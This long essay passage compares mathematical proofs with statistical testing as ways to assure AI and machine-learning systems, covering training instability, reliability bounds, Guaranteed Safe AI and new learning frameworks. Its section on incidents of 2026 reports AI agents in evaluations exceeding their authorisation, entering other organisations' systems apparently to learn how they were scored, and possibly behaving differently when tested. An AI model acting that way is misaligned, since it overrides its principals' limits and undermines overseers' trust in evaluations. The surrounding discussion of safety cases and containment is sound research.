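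A network has many parameters, so the relevant number is the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. Classical theory recommends a step size $\eta$ small enough to keep the sharpness below $2/\eta$ throughout training. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that networks train well without meeting this condition. The sharpness rises until it reaches $2/\eta$, then hovers at or just above that value. The loss goes up and down over short periods but keeps falling over long ones.

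In one experiment, a small network was trained on 5,000 images with a step size of 0.01, which puts the sharpness threshold at 200. After the sharpness crossed that threshold, the parameters began to swing with growing amplitude, as the formula predicts. The loss spiked about 215 steps later, but training did not diverge, and the loss began to fall again.

Keeping the step size small enough for stable training is possible but slow. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, training took 3,700 steps with a stable step size and 1,000 with a larger one. When they trained a standard image network with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228, so the step size would have to stay below 0.0009 for training to remain stable throughout. They call such step sizes completely unreasonable for standard networks on this kind of data.

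Later work explains the recovery. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, gives an example with two parameters and the loss

$$\tfrac12\,(y+x)\,x^2 - \varepsilon\,(x+y)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is small. When $x$ is near zero, $y$ is the curvature in the direction of $x$. Each step of gradient descent changes $y$ by

$$\eta\left(\varepsilon - \frac{x^2}{2}\right)$$

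While $x$ is small, the curvature rises. Once the curvature passes $2/\eta$, $x$ starts to swing. When the swings exceed $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, $y$ starts to decrease and the curvature falls back. With $\eta = 0.3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the curvature threshold is about 6.7, and the swings must exceed about 0.14 to lower the curvature. The instability therefore corrects itself. The formula for a fixed curvature does not account for this correction, because the swings change the curvature.

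*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a differential equation for the smoothed path of training. The path follows the loss downhill while keeping the sharpness from exceeding $2/\eta$, and the equation accurately predicted the smoothed loss curves of several practical types of network. The derivation is informal and covers only training that uses all the data at every step, which is not how engineers train large models. Berthier derives the same equation in a limiting case, but calls the results conjectures with strong supporting evidence. *Edge Flow* (2026) proposes another continuous model that also reproduces the spikes, and notes that standard tools of optimisation theory do not apply in this regime.

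This is good evidence that a provable condition can be sufficient without being necessary, and that insisting on it can have serious drawbacks. However, the theory that explained the success came from treating training as a dynamical system. That theory covers the stability of a training run, not how the finished network responds to changes.

The best training settings also tend to be close to ones that fail. In *Neural network training makes beautiful fractals*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) repeatedly trained a tiny network with different step sizes for its two layers and mapped which combinations converged. Training was usually fastest near the boundary with divergence. That boundary is fractal, with detail at every scale that 16-digit arithmetic can resolve, so a minute change in a step size near it can decide whether training succeeds. The networks had 16 hidden units and were mostly trained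 on random data, so it is unknown how far the detailed findings apply to large models.

### What unstable training costs

Training large models near the boundary causes loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. Engineers training PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, saw roughly 20. According to *COPUS* (2026), they went back to a saved copy from about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. Narrow spikes usually pass on their own, but wide ones need intervention.

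Training large models can still be unstable. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes restarts and rollbacks in the training of a family of open models with up to 375 billion parameters. In an earlier model from the same project, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. In the most comparable new model, which has 32 billion parameters, only 52% did, so a run can still go wrong after its early stages.

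Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, study a more damaging kind of loss spike that appears only after prolonged training and from which the run does not recover. They trace these "time-bomb spikes" to rounding errors that grow rapidly in the network's final layer before the collapse. Lower numerical precision makes the collapse happen earlier. Changing the training method for that layer made long runs more stable.

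Whether a training run diverges can also depend on chance. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), two of four runs on data with deliberately added noise diverged, although the four differed only in their random seed. Without the added noise, none of 20 seeds diverged at any model size tested.

Good performance does not show whether training can withstand a brief disturbance. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* reports an experiment in which three reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD3, were trained on a simulated running robot. After the three reached comparable scores, the researchers briefly raised the step size. Only PPO collapsed, and it never recovered.

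Theory can't yet prevent these failures in general. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows how crossing the curvature threshold produces a spike in a two-parameter model, but lists as an open problem whether spikes in large runs work the same way. For now, developers can tolerate unstable training because saved copies limit the damage to lost time and computation, so this case would be a poor guide to failures that nobody can roll back.

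### How much testing can establish

Suppose a system fails each trial independently with probability $p$. It gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives, to a good approximation,

$$p = \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ trials without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$. Testing is therefore a practical way to establish everyday reliability, but showing that failures are very rare would take too many trials.

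*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems such as flight controls, which are typically required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this requirement would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one copy, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running in parallel. If one failure occurs during the test, the total rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

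Engineers can add redundancy by installing several independently written programs and letting them vote, but the calculated benefit depends on the programs failing independently. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can demonstrate this independence at these rates without an equally impossible amount of testing. The voting scheme that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle relied on a similar assumption.

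In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe. This would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

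Commercial fleets have since made the calculation less discouraging. A study by the self-driving company Waymo (Kusano et al., 2025) compared crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse were 85% less frequent. This is strong evidence about injuries but weaker evidence about deaths, because average American drivers would have caused only about 0.6 deaths over that distance. Waymo also kept updating its software, so a series of slightly different systems drove those miles.

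The formula also assumes that failures are independent. In the San Francisco power cut, many Waymo cars stopped at once, and Carchidi reports that the company's remote operators appeared to be overwhelmed. Millions of uneventful trips on ordinary days are poor evidence of how the cars will perform on a day like that, or against an attacker who searches for conditions that cause a failure.

### Guaranteed safe AI

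If testing cannot reach the rarest failures, a proof might. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework with three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. It can include probabilities where the outcome is uncertain.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

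The certified controllers of Yang and colleagues already fit this pattern on a small scale. The drone's equations are the world model, the requirement that it settle at its target is the specification, and a program checks the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply the same pattern to systems that affect cities, networks and people.

How far that is possible depends mostly on the world model. The probability of an unacceptable outcome is at most the bound the verifier proves plus the probability that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. If the proven bound is one in a million but the model has a 1% chance of such an error, the total bound is about 1%, and a better proof cannot bring it below that.

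In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs concern symbols and yield strong guarantees about the physical world only if the model and the measurements of the world's starting state are accurate enough. The threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, involve living bodies and societies that nobody can model in that detail. He doubts that AI will remove these obstacles soon enough to help. He adds that a mathematical proof is easy to share and check, but checking a claim about a physical device also requires someone to keep inspecting the device.

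*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) argues that the proposal needs neither certainty nor a complete model of the world. Engineers already use simplified models to make quantitative safety arguments about aircraft and power stations. A model can be deliberately pessimistic, so that its errors make the system look more dangerous than it is. Researchers can also begin with tasks in relatively well-understood environments.

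This is a better answer to Dickson for a power grid than for a general assistant. A pessimistic model of a grid still leaves the operator plenty of permitted actions, while a pessimistic model of everything that might follow from an email could forbid almost every action the assistant could take. A less pessimistic model might omit the consequence that matters.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million of public money for Safeguarded AI, a programme to work on the proposal, with Dalrymple as its first director. One of the programme's central ideas was a "gatekeeper", a verified component that checks a more capable but untrusted AI's actions before it takes them. Nguyen judges that verification methods remain difficult to scale to modern networks or work only where someone can specify correctness precisely.

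### The incidents of 2026

Both views faced a practical test in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents undergoing evaluations had exceeded their authorisation and entered other organisations' computer systems. METR, which investigated one incident at OpenAI, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation would be scored. In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

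A proof of structural stability would not have addressed these failures, because unwanted behaviour can also be structurally stable. In the double well, for example, the left attractor is as structurally stable as the right one. An agent that reliably pursues a high score by forbidden means could pass a test for structural stability, and its stability would make this behaviour harder to remove.

A more relevant kind of proof comes from control theory. A barrier certificate is a function that is negative at every permitted starting state and positive at every forbidden state, and that never rises along a trajectory, so a system that has one can never reach a forbidden state. But somebody has to specify which states are forbidden and how the agent's actions change the state. This is straightforward for a drone that must avoid a wall. "Do only what the user authorised" is much harder to specify,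 since people seldom list everything they have not authorised.

It is easier to prove something about the barriers around an agent than about the agent itself. In 2009 Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code, behaves as its specification requires. A kernel can control which programs may use which resources. As long as the hardware works as assumed, the proof holds whatever those programs try to do, so this kind of guarantee doesn't require a theory of the agent's goals.

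A verified kernel would not have prevented every incident either. Anthropic's cases occurred in evaluations that people had configured wrongly, and the kernel enforces whatever permissions it is given. An agent with a legitimate outside connection can also misuse that connection without breaking any rule the kernel enforces.

Testing also has a mixed record. Internal tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra's problem before the public release, as defenders say tests should, but the earlier incidents happened during tests. When an agent is capable enough to act outside its test environment, evaluating it puts other people at risk, so developers need some assurance before they start testing.

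OpenAI has called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have long asked for them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several forms the argument could take for AI. A developer might argue that a system cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would stop one, or that the system can be trusted despite being able to cause one.

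A safety case can combine test results with proofs about particular components, so it suits systems that neither method covers completely. But it can look thorough while resting on one poorly supported step. For an agent that may recognise when it is being tested, the weak step is likely to be the inference from its behaviour in evaluations to its behaviour in use.

### Capability and safe use

The strong thesis is well supported as a claim about capability. Engineers trained very capable networks outside the region where classical theory guaranteed stability, and fixed many of the failures by trial and error. If they had insisted on proofs first, they probably would not have built these networks yet.

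Safe use has a different requirement, which depends on how bad a failure would be and whether anyone could undo it. If an assistant drafts letters that people read before sending, a few hundred trials can establish that its error rate is acceptable. If a company runs a million agent tasks a day and will accept one disaster in ten years, it would need about 11 billion tasks without a disaster to be 95% confident of meeting that standard, by the $3/n$ rule. That would take thirty years at the same rate, so the company needs other evidence before it starts, such as limits on what the agents can access.

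Carchidi observes that language models have spread mostly through work where failures do little damage, and remain largely absent from safety-critical systems. Both sides of the dispute can cite this pattern, since defenders can point to how much useful work needs no guarantee, and critics to the uses that remain closed without one. But the agents in the 2026 incidents were doing computer tasks, not running aircraft or power stations, in what their developers took to be contained environments. The danger came from what the agents could reach rather than from the job they had been given.

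## How the two approaches can be compared fairly

Someone choosing between tests and proofs for a particular job needs to know how well a system built each way would do that job. Few published results show this, because researchers in the two traditions usually work on different problems and score them differently. The choice of problem or score can therefore determine the result of a comparison before it is run.

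### Mismatched comparisons

Some comparisons are unfair to the statistical approach:

- A critic may set a theorem about known equations against performance in an unknown world, such as Tucker's proof about the Lorenz attractor against the record of Waymo's cars in city traffic.
- A critic may set a toy system, such as Beer's circle-catching agent, against open-ended tasks. A language model with only 14 neurons would also be much easier to analyse.
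- One side may get the equations free, as a forecaster who had the equations behind Gilpin's data would have done.

Others are unfair to the structural dynamical approach:

- A defender may cite average accuracy when the claim concerned behaviour after a change. The network that sorted digits by colour did well on the first measure and badly on the second.
- A defender may cite short-term error when the claim concerned long-run statistics, which one of Park and colleagues' Lorenz networks got wrong despite its small errors.
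- One side may have had decades of investment and far more computing power. If the tiny DynaMix had lost to Chronos, nobody could have said whether the idea or the budget was at fault.

The drone race avoided most of these problems, but none of its controllers came with a proof for the real drone.

### What each guarantee covers

Guarantees are as hard to compare as scores, because they concern different properties.

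| Guarantee | What it is about | Assumptions | Perturbation covered | Always or on average | Margin known? | Largest system reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural stability | The pattern of all trajectories | Exact, smooth equations | Any small enough change to the equations | Always | Rarely | Lorenz's 3 equations, in a weaker form |
| Lyapunov certificate | Whether one system settles at its target | Exact equations, or known limits on their error | A different starting state, and sometimes errors in the equations | Always, within the certified region | Yes | About 20 variables, with a learned function |
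| Test-set bound | A model's error rate | Fresh i.i.d. examples that played no part in choosing the model | None | On average, at a stated confidence | Yes | Any size |
| Conformal coverage | How often a set of labels contains the right one | New cases from the same source as the calibration cases | None | On average | Yes | Any size |
| Smoothing radius | One answer to one input | Enough noisy samples | Any change to the input smaller than the radius | Always for that input, at a stated confidence | Yes | ImageNet classifiers, with about 150,000 input values |

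No guarantee in the table combines a large system with a large change of conditions.

The sizes in the last column depend on the type of system as well as the guarantee. Engineers can compute Lyapunov functions for linear systems with far more than 20 variables.

### A protocol

Five rules would remove most of the mismatches:

1. Both sides do the same task and agree beforehand on what counts as success.
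2. Both sides get the same prior information. If one side gets the equations, the other may use them too, for example to build a simulator.
3. The organisers declare the kinds and sizes of perturbation before either side starts work.
4. The organisers report success inside the certified range separately from success outside it.
5. Each side counts all its costs: data, computing time and engineers' work, including the work of finding a proof.

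Suppose the task is to balance a pole whose mass changes. The pole is a light rod, one metre long, with a weight on top and a motor at the hinge. If $\theta$ is its lean from upright in radians, $m$ the weight's mass, $l$ the length of the rod, $g$ gravity and $u$ the motor's torque, then

$$m l^2\,\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = m g l\,\sin\theta + u$$

The task starts with the pole at rest, leaning 10°. A controller succeeds if it brings the pole within 1° of upright in ten seconds and keeps it there for a minute.

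**Prior information.** The contest needs two versions. In the first, both teams get the equation and know that the mass will be between 0.5 and 1.5 kg. The proof team designs a controller from the equation, and the learning team trains a network in a simulator built from it. In the second, both teams get only an hour of recordings from the real pole. The proof team must then estimate the equation, and if it is only 95% confident in its estimate, it can be at most 95% confident that its certificate applies to the real pole.

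The controllers should also have the same information while they run. A network with memory could estimate the mass from the pole's movements, so the proof team should be allowed to use an adaptive controller that does the same.

**Perturbations.** The organisers announce that someone may change the weight once during a run, to anything between 0.5 and 1.5 kg. They also announce some harder trials, with weights of up to 2 kg and a delay in the motor.

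The proof team might choose the rule

$$u = -k\theta - c\,\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

with $k = 15$ and $c = 5$, and the Lyapunov function

$$V = \tfrac12 m l^2\Big(\frac{d\theta}{dt}\Big)^2 + \tfrac12 k\theta^2 - mgl\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

When $k > mgl$, $V$ is positive everywhere except at upright, because $1-\cos\theta$ is never more than $\theta^2/2$. It changes at the rate $-c\,(d\theta/dt)^2$, so it falls whenever the pole is moving, and the pole can stay at rest only when upright. The pole therefore settles upright for every mass below $k/(gl)$, or about 1.53 kg, if the motor can supply the torque the rule specifies. The proof works from any starting state, so it covers a single change of weight, but not endless changes, since each one can raise $V$.

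**Results inside and outside the range.** The equation predicts what this controller will do:

| Mass | Certified? | Result from a lean of 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | Yes | Within 1° after about 2 seconds |
| 1.5 kg | Yes | Within 1° after about 36 seconds |
| 1.6 kg | No | Settles at a lean of about 29° |
| 2 kg | No | Settles at a lean of about 71° |

The controller meets the ten-second limit only up to about 1.4 kg. At 1.5 kg it fails the task even though the certificate is valid, because the proof does not include a time limit.

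Raising $k$ to 25 would extend the certified range to 2.55 kg, but the controller would tolerate less delay. With a 1 kg weight, a delay of about 0.24 seconds destabilises the original controller, while 0.16 seconds is enough to destabilise the stiffer one. A change that widens the certified range for one perturbation can therefore make a system more fragile to another.

The learning team might test its network with 300 randomly chosen weights between 0.5 and 1.5 kg. If the network passes every test, its failure rate over that range is below 1% with 95% confidence. But a network that failed at every weight between 1.49 and 1.50 kg would still pass all 300 tests about one time in twenty. The organisers should therefore also search for the weights at which each controller performs worst.

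Both controllers should undergo the same checks, so the team with the proof should run its controller on the real pole, and the learning team should try to certify its network with a verifier. The teams should also report results inside and outside the certified range separately. If 5% of the trials fall outside that range, a controller that fails every one of them can still score 95% overall.

For this pole, the proof takes a few lines and no data, while the network needs many simulated trials. In the version without the equation, the proof team also has to find one. Which approach takes less work can change as systems grow, as the verification times for Yang and colleagues' controllers suggest.

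### Osmani's framework

Some researchers want a single theory that covers both approaches. Osmani (2026), in *SMGI*, describes a learning system by six components: its representation of the world, the models it can choose from, its prior preferences among them, the criteria for judging it, the environments it may meet, and its memory. (SMGI stands for Structural Model of General Intelligence.) Unlike most learning theory, the framework allows all of these to change while the system runs. The system must meet four obligations, which the pole can illustrate:

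- **Structural closure.** There must be a set of permitted states that the system never leaves, whichever permitted change occurs. The pole's lean and speed would have to stay within set limits for every allowed weight.
- **Dynamical stability.** A Lyapunov-like function $V$ must not grow without limit. If $s_t$ is the system's state at time $t$, the expected value of $V(s_t)$ may never exceed $B\,V(s_0)+B$ for some constant $B$.
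- **Bounded statistical capacity.** The complexity of the models available to the system must stay below a fixed limit. A control rule with two adjustable numbers, $k$ and $c$, easily qualifies.
- **Evaluative invariance.** A protected part of the criteria must survive every change. "Within 1° of upright" must still count as success after someone changes the weight.

As written, the stability obligation excludes no system, because the designer may choose any non-negative $V$, and $V = 0$ satisfies the condition for every system. Osmani uses $V = 0$ in a proof that closure can fail while the other obligations hold. The condition is restrictive only in the main theorem, which also requires that the losses in two states never differ by more than $L$ times the difference in $V$.

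The theorem combines a PAC-Bayes bound with a term for the system's movement. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over $n$ observations,

$$R \;\le\; \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{2(n-1)}} + 2L\big(B\,V(s_0)+B\big)$$

Here $R$ is the true average loss after a permitted change, $\hat R$ is the loss measured under the same changed conditions, and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is how far training has moved the distribution over models from its prior $P$ to its final form $Q$. Suppose this distance is 1,000, $L = 0.1$, $B\,V(s_0)+B = 0.5$, and $\delta = 0.05$. With a million observations, the square root adds 2.2 percentage points and the last term adds 10. With ten million, the square root adds 0.7 points, but the last term still adds 10.

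In an appendix, Osmani derives a different last term, which does shrink as data accumulate. That derivation appears to contain a mistake. Osmani allows one altered observation to affect every later loss, but then calculates the effect on the average as if only one loss had changed. Correcting this would require a further assumption, for example that these effects die out quickly.

To apply the theorem, an engineer needs a suitable $V$, a value for $L$, and a PAC-Bayes inequality that holds for dependent observations. Osmani takes the inequality from other researchers' work and calls such assumptions "contractual obligations" for any future algorithm. There must also be at least one permitted state, and Osmani acknowledges that there may be none in very chaotic environments or under strict constraints.

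The permitted changes must also be small under some measure of distance between environments. Osmani calls finding a meaningful measure for images, text and software tools a major open challenge. A second version of the theorem adds a penalty proportional to the largest permitted change. This version resembles the statistical bound on error under distribution shift.

Osmani also proves that the framework includes ordinary machine learning as a special case and is strictly broader. The proof uses two criteria that rank a pair of models in opposite orders, which no single fixed ranking can match. An engineer could reply that one loss function can take the current situation as an input and change its ranking accordingly. Osmani (2026) answers in *General Machine Learning Theory for Learning Under Variable Regimes* that adding such details to a task's description hides the real question of whether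 the system is still learning the same thing after the change. The concern is reasonable, but it does not show that systems built on the framework would perform better.

*SMGI* contains no algorithm or experiments. Osmani sketches a test in which researchers make an environment steadily harder in one respect, such as how often the criteria change, and compare a system that follows the framework with an ordinary one. Both systems would get the same data, computing power and number of interactions, as a fair comparison requires. But Osmani would score them by the framework's own obligations, and a defender of the statistical approach would also want to count success at a task outside the framework.

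Both works are preprints by a single author, and there is no sign yet of independent review or testing of either. In the later one, Osmani calls the stability theorem a template and says the work is not a complete quantitative theory. For now, the framework is most useful as a list of what someone would have to prove about a system that keeps changing.

### Teleodynamic learning

Teleodynamic learning is a more concrete proposal, with a working program. As ter Horst and Zambrano (2026), in *Teleodynamic Learning*, define it, a system must meet five conditions:

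- It adjusts its parameters quickly and its structure slowly.
- It has an internal supply of "energy" that learning uses up or replenishes.
- It judges each structural change by its immediate effect on error, complexity and energy.
- It stops changing its structure without an outside limit.
- It passes through recognisable phases of growth.

Ter Horst and Zambrano's program, DE11, classifies examples with logical rules that people can read. On a standard set of iris flowers it scored 93.3%, compared with 91.1% for logistic regression, a simple statistical method. The test set has only 45 flowers, so the difference is one flower. On small images of handwritten digits, DE11 scored 55.9%, which ter Horst and Zambrano call a failure.

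The experiments do not test the central idea well. DE11 starts with 10,000 units of energy and loses 10 for each wrong prediction and at most 8 for each structural change. In the main version, structural changes end after 500 steps or 20 changes, so energy can fall by at most 5,160 units during that period and never runs low enough to block a change. Energy affects the program's choices only through a small fixed penalty on each change.

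Those limits also conflict with the requirement that the structure stop changing by itself. Ter Horst and Zambrano report that the structure usually settled before the limit, at a median of step 450. But when they removed the limits, the program accumulated more than 40 rules instead of 22, and accuracy on the iris data fell to 86.7%. They have not proved that the structure must eventually settle without the limits.

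Ter Horst and Zambrano have a theorem on the convergence of the parameters. According to the abstract, such guarantees rest on geometry rather than convexity (the absence of separate valleys in the loss), but the proof uses convexity. They describe the loss of DE11, the program they tested, as highly non-convex, so the theorem does not cover DE11. They also leave open whether its errors on new data can be bounded, so for now the evidence for DE11 comes from the same kind of held-out test that the statistical approach relies on.
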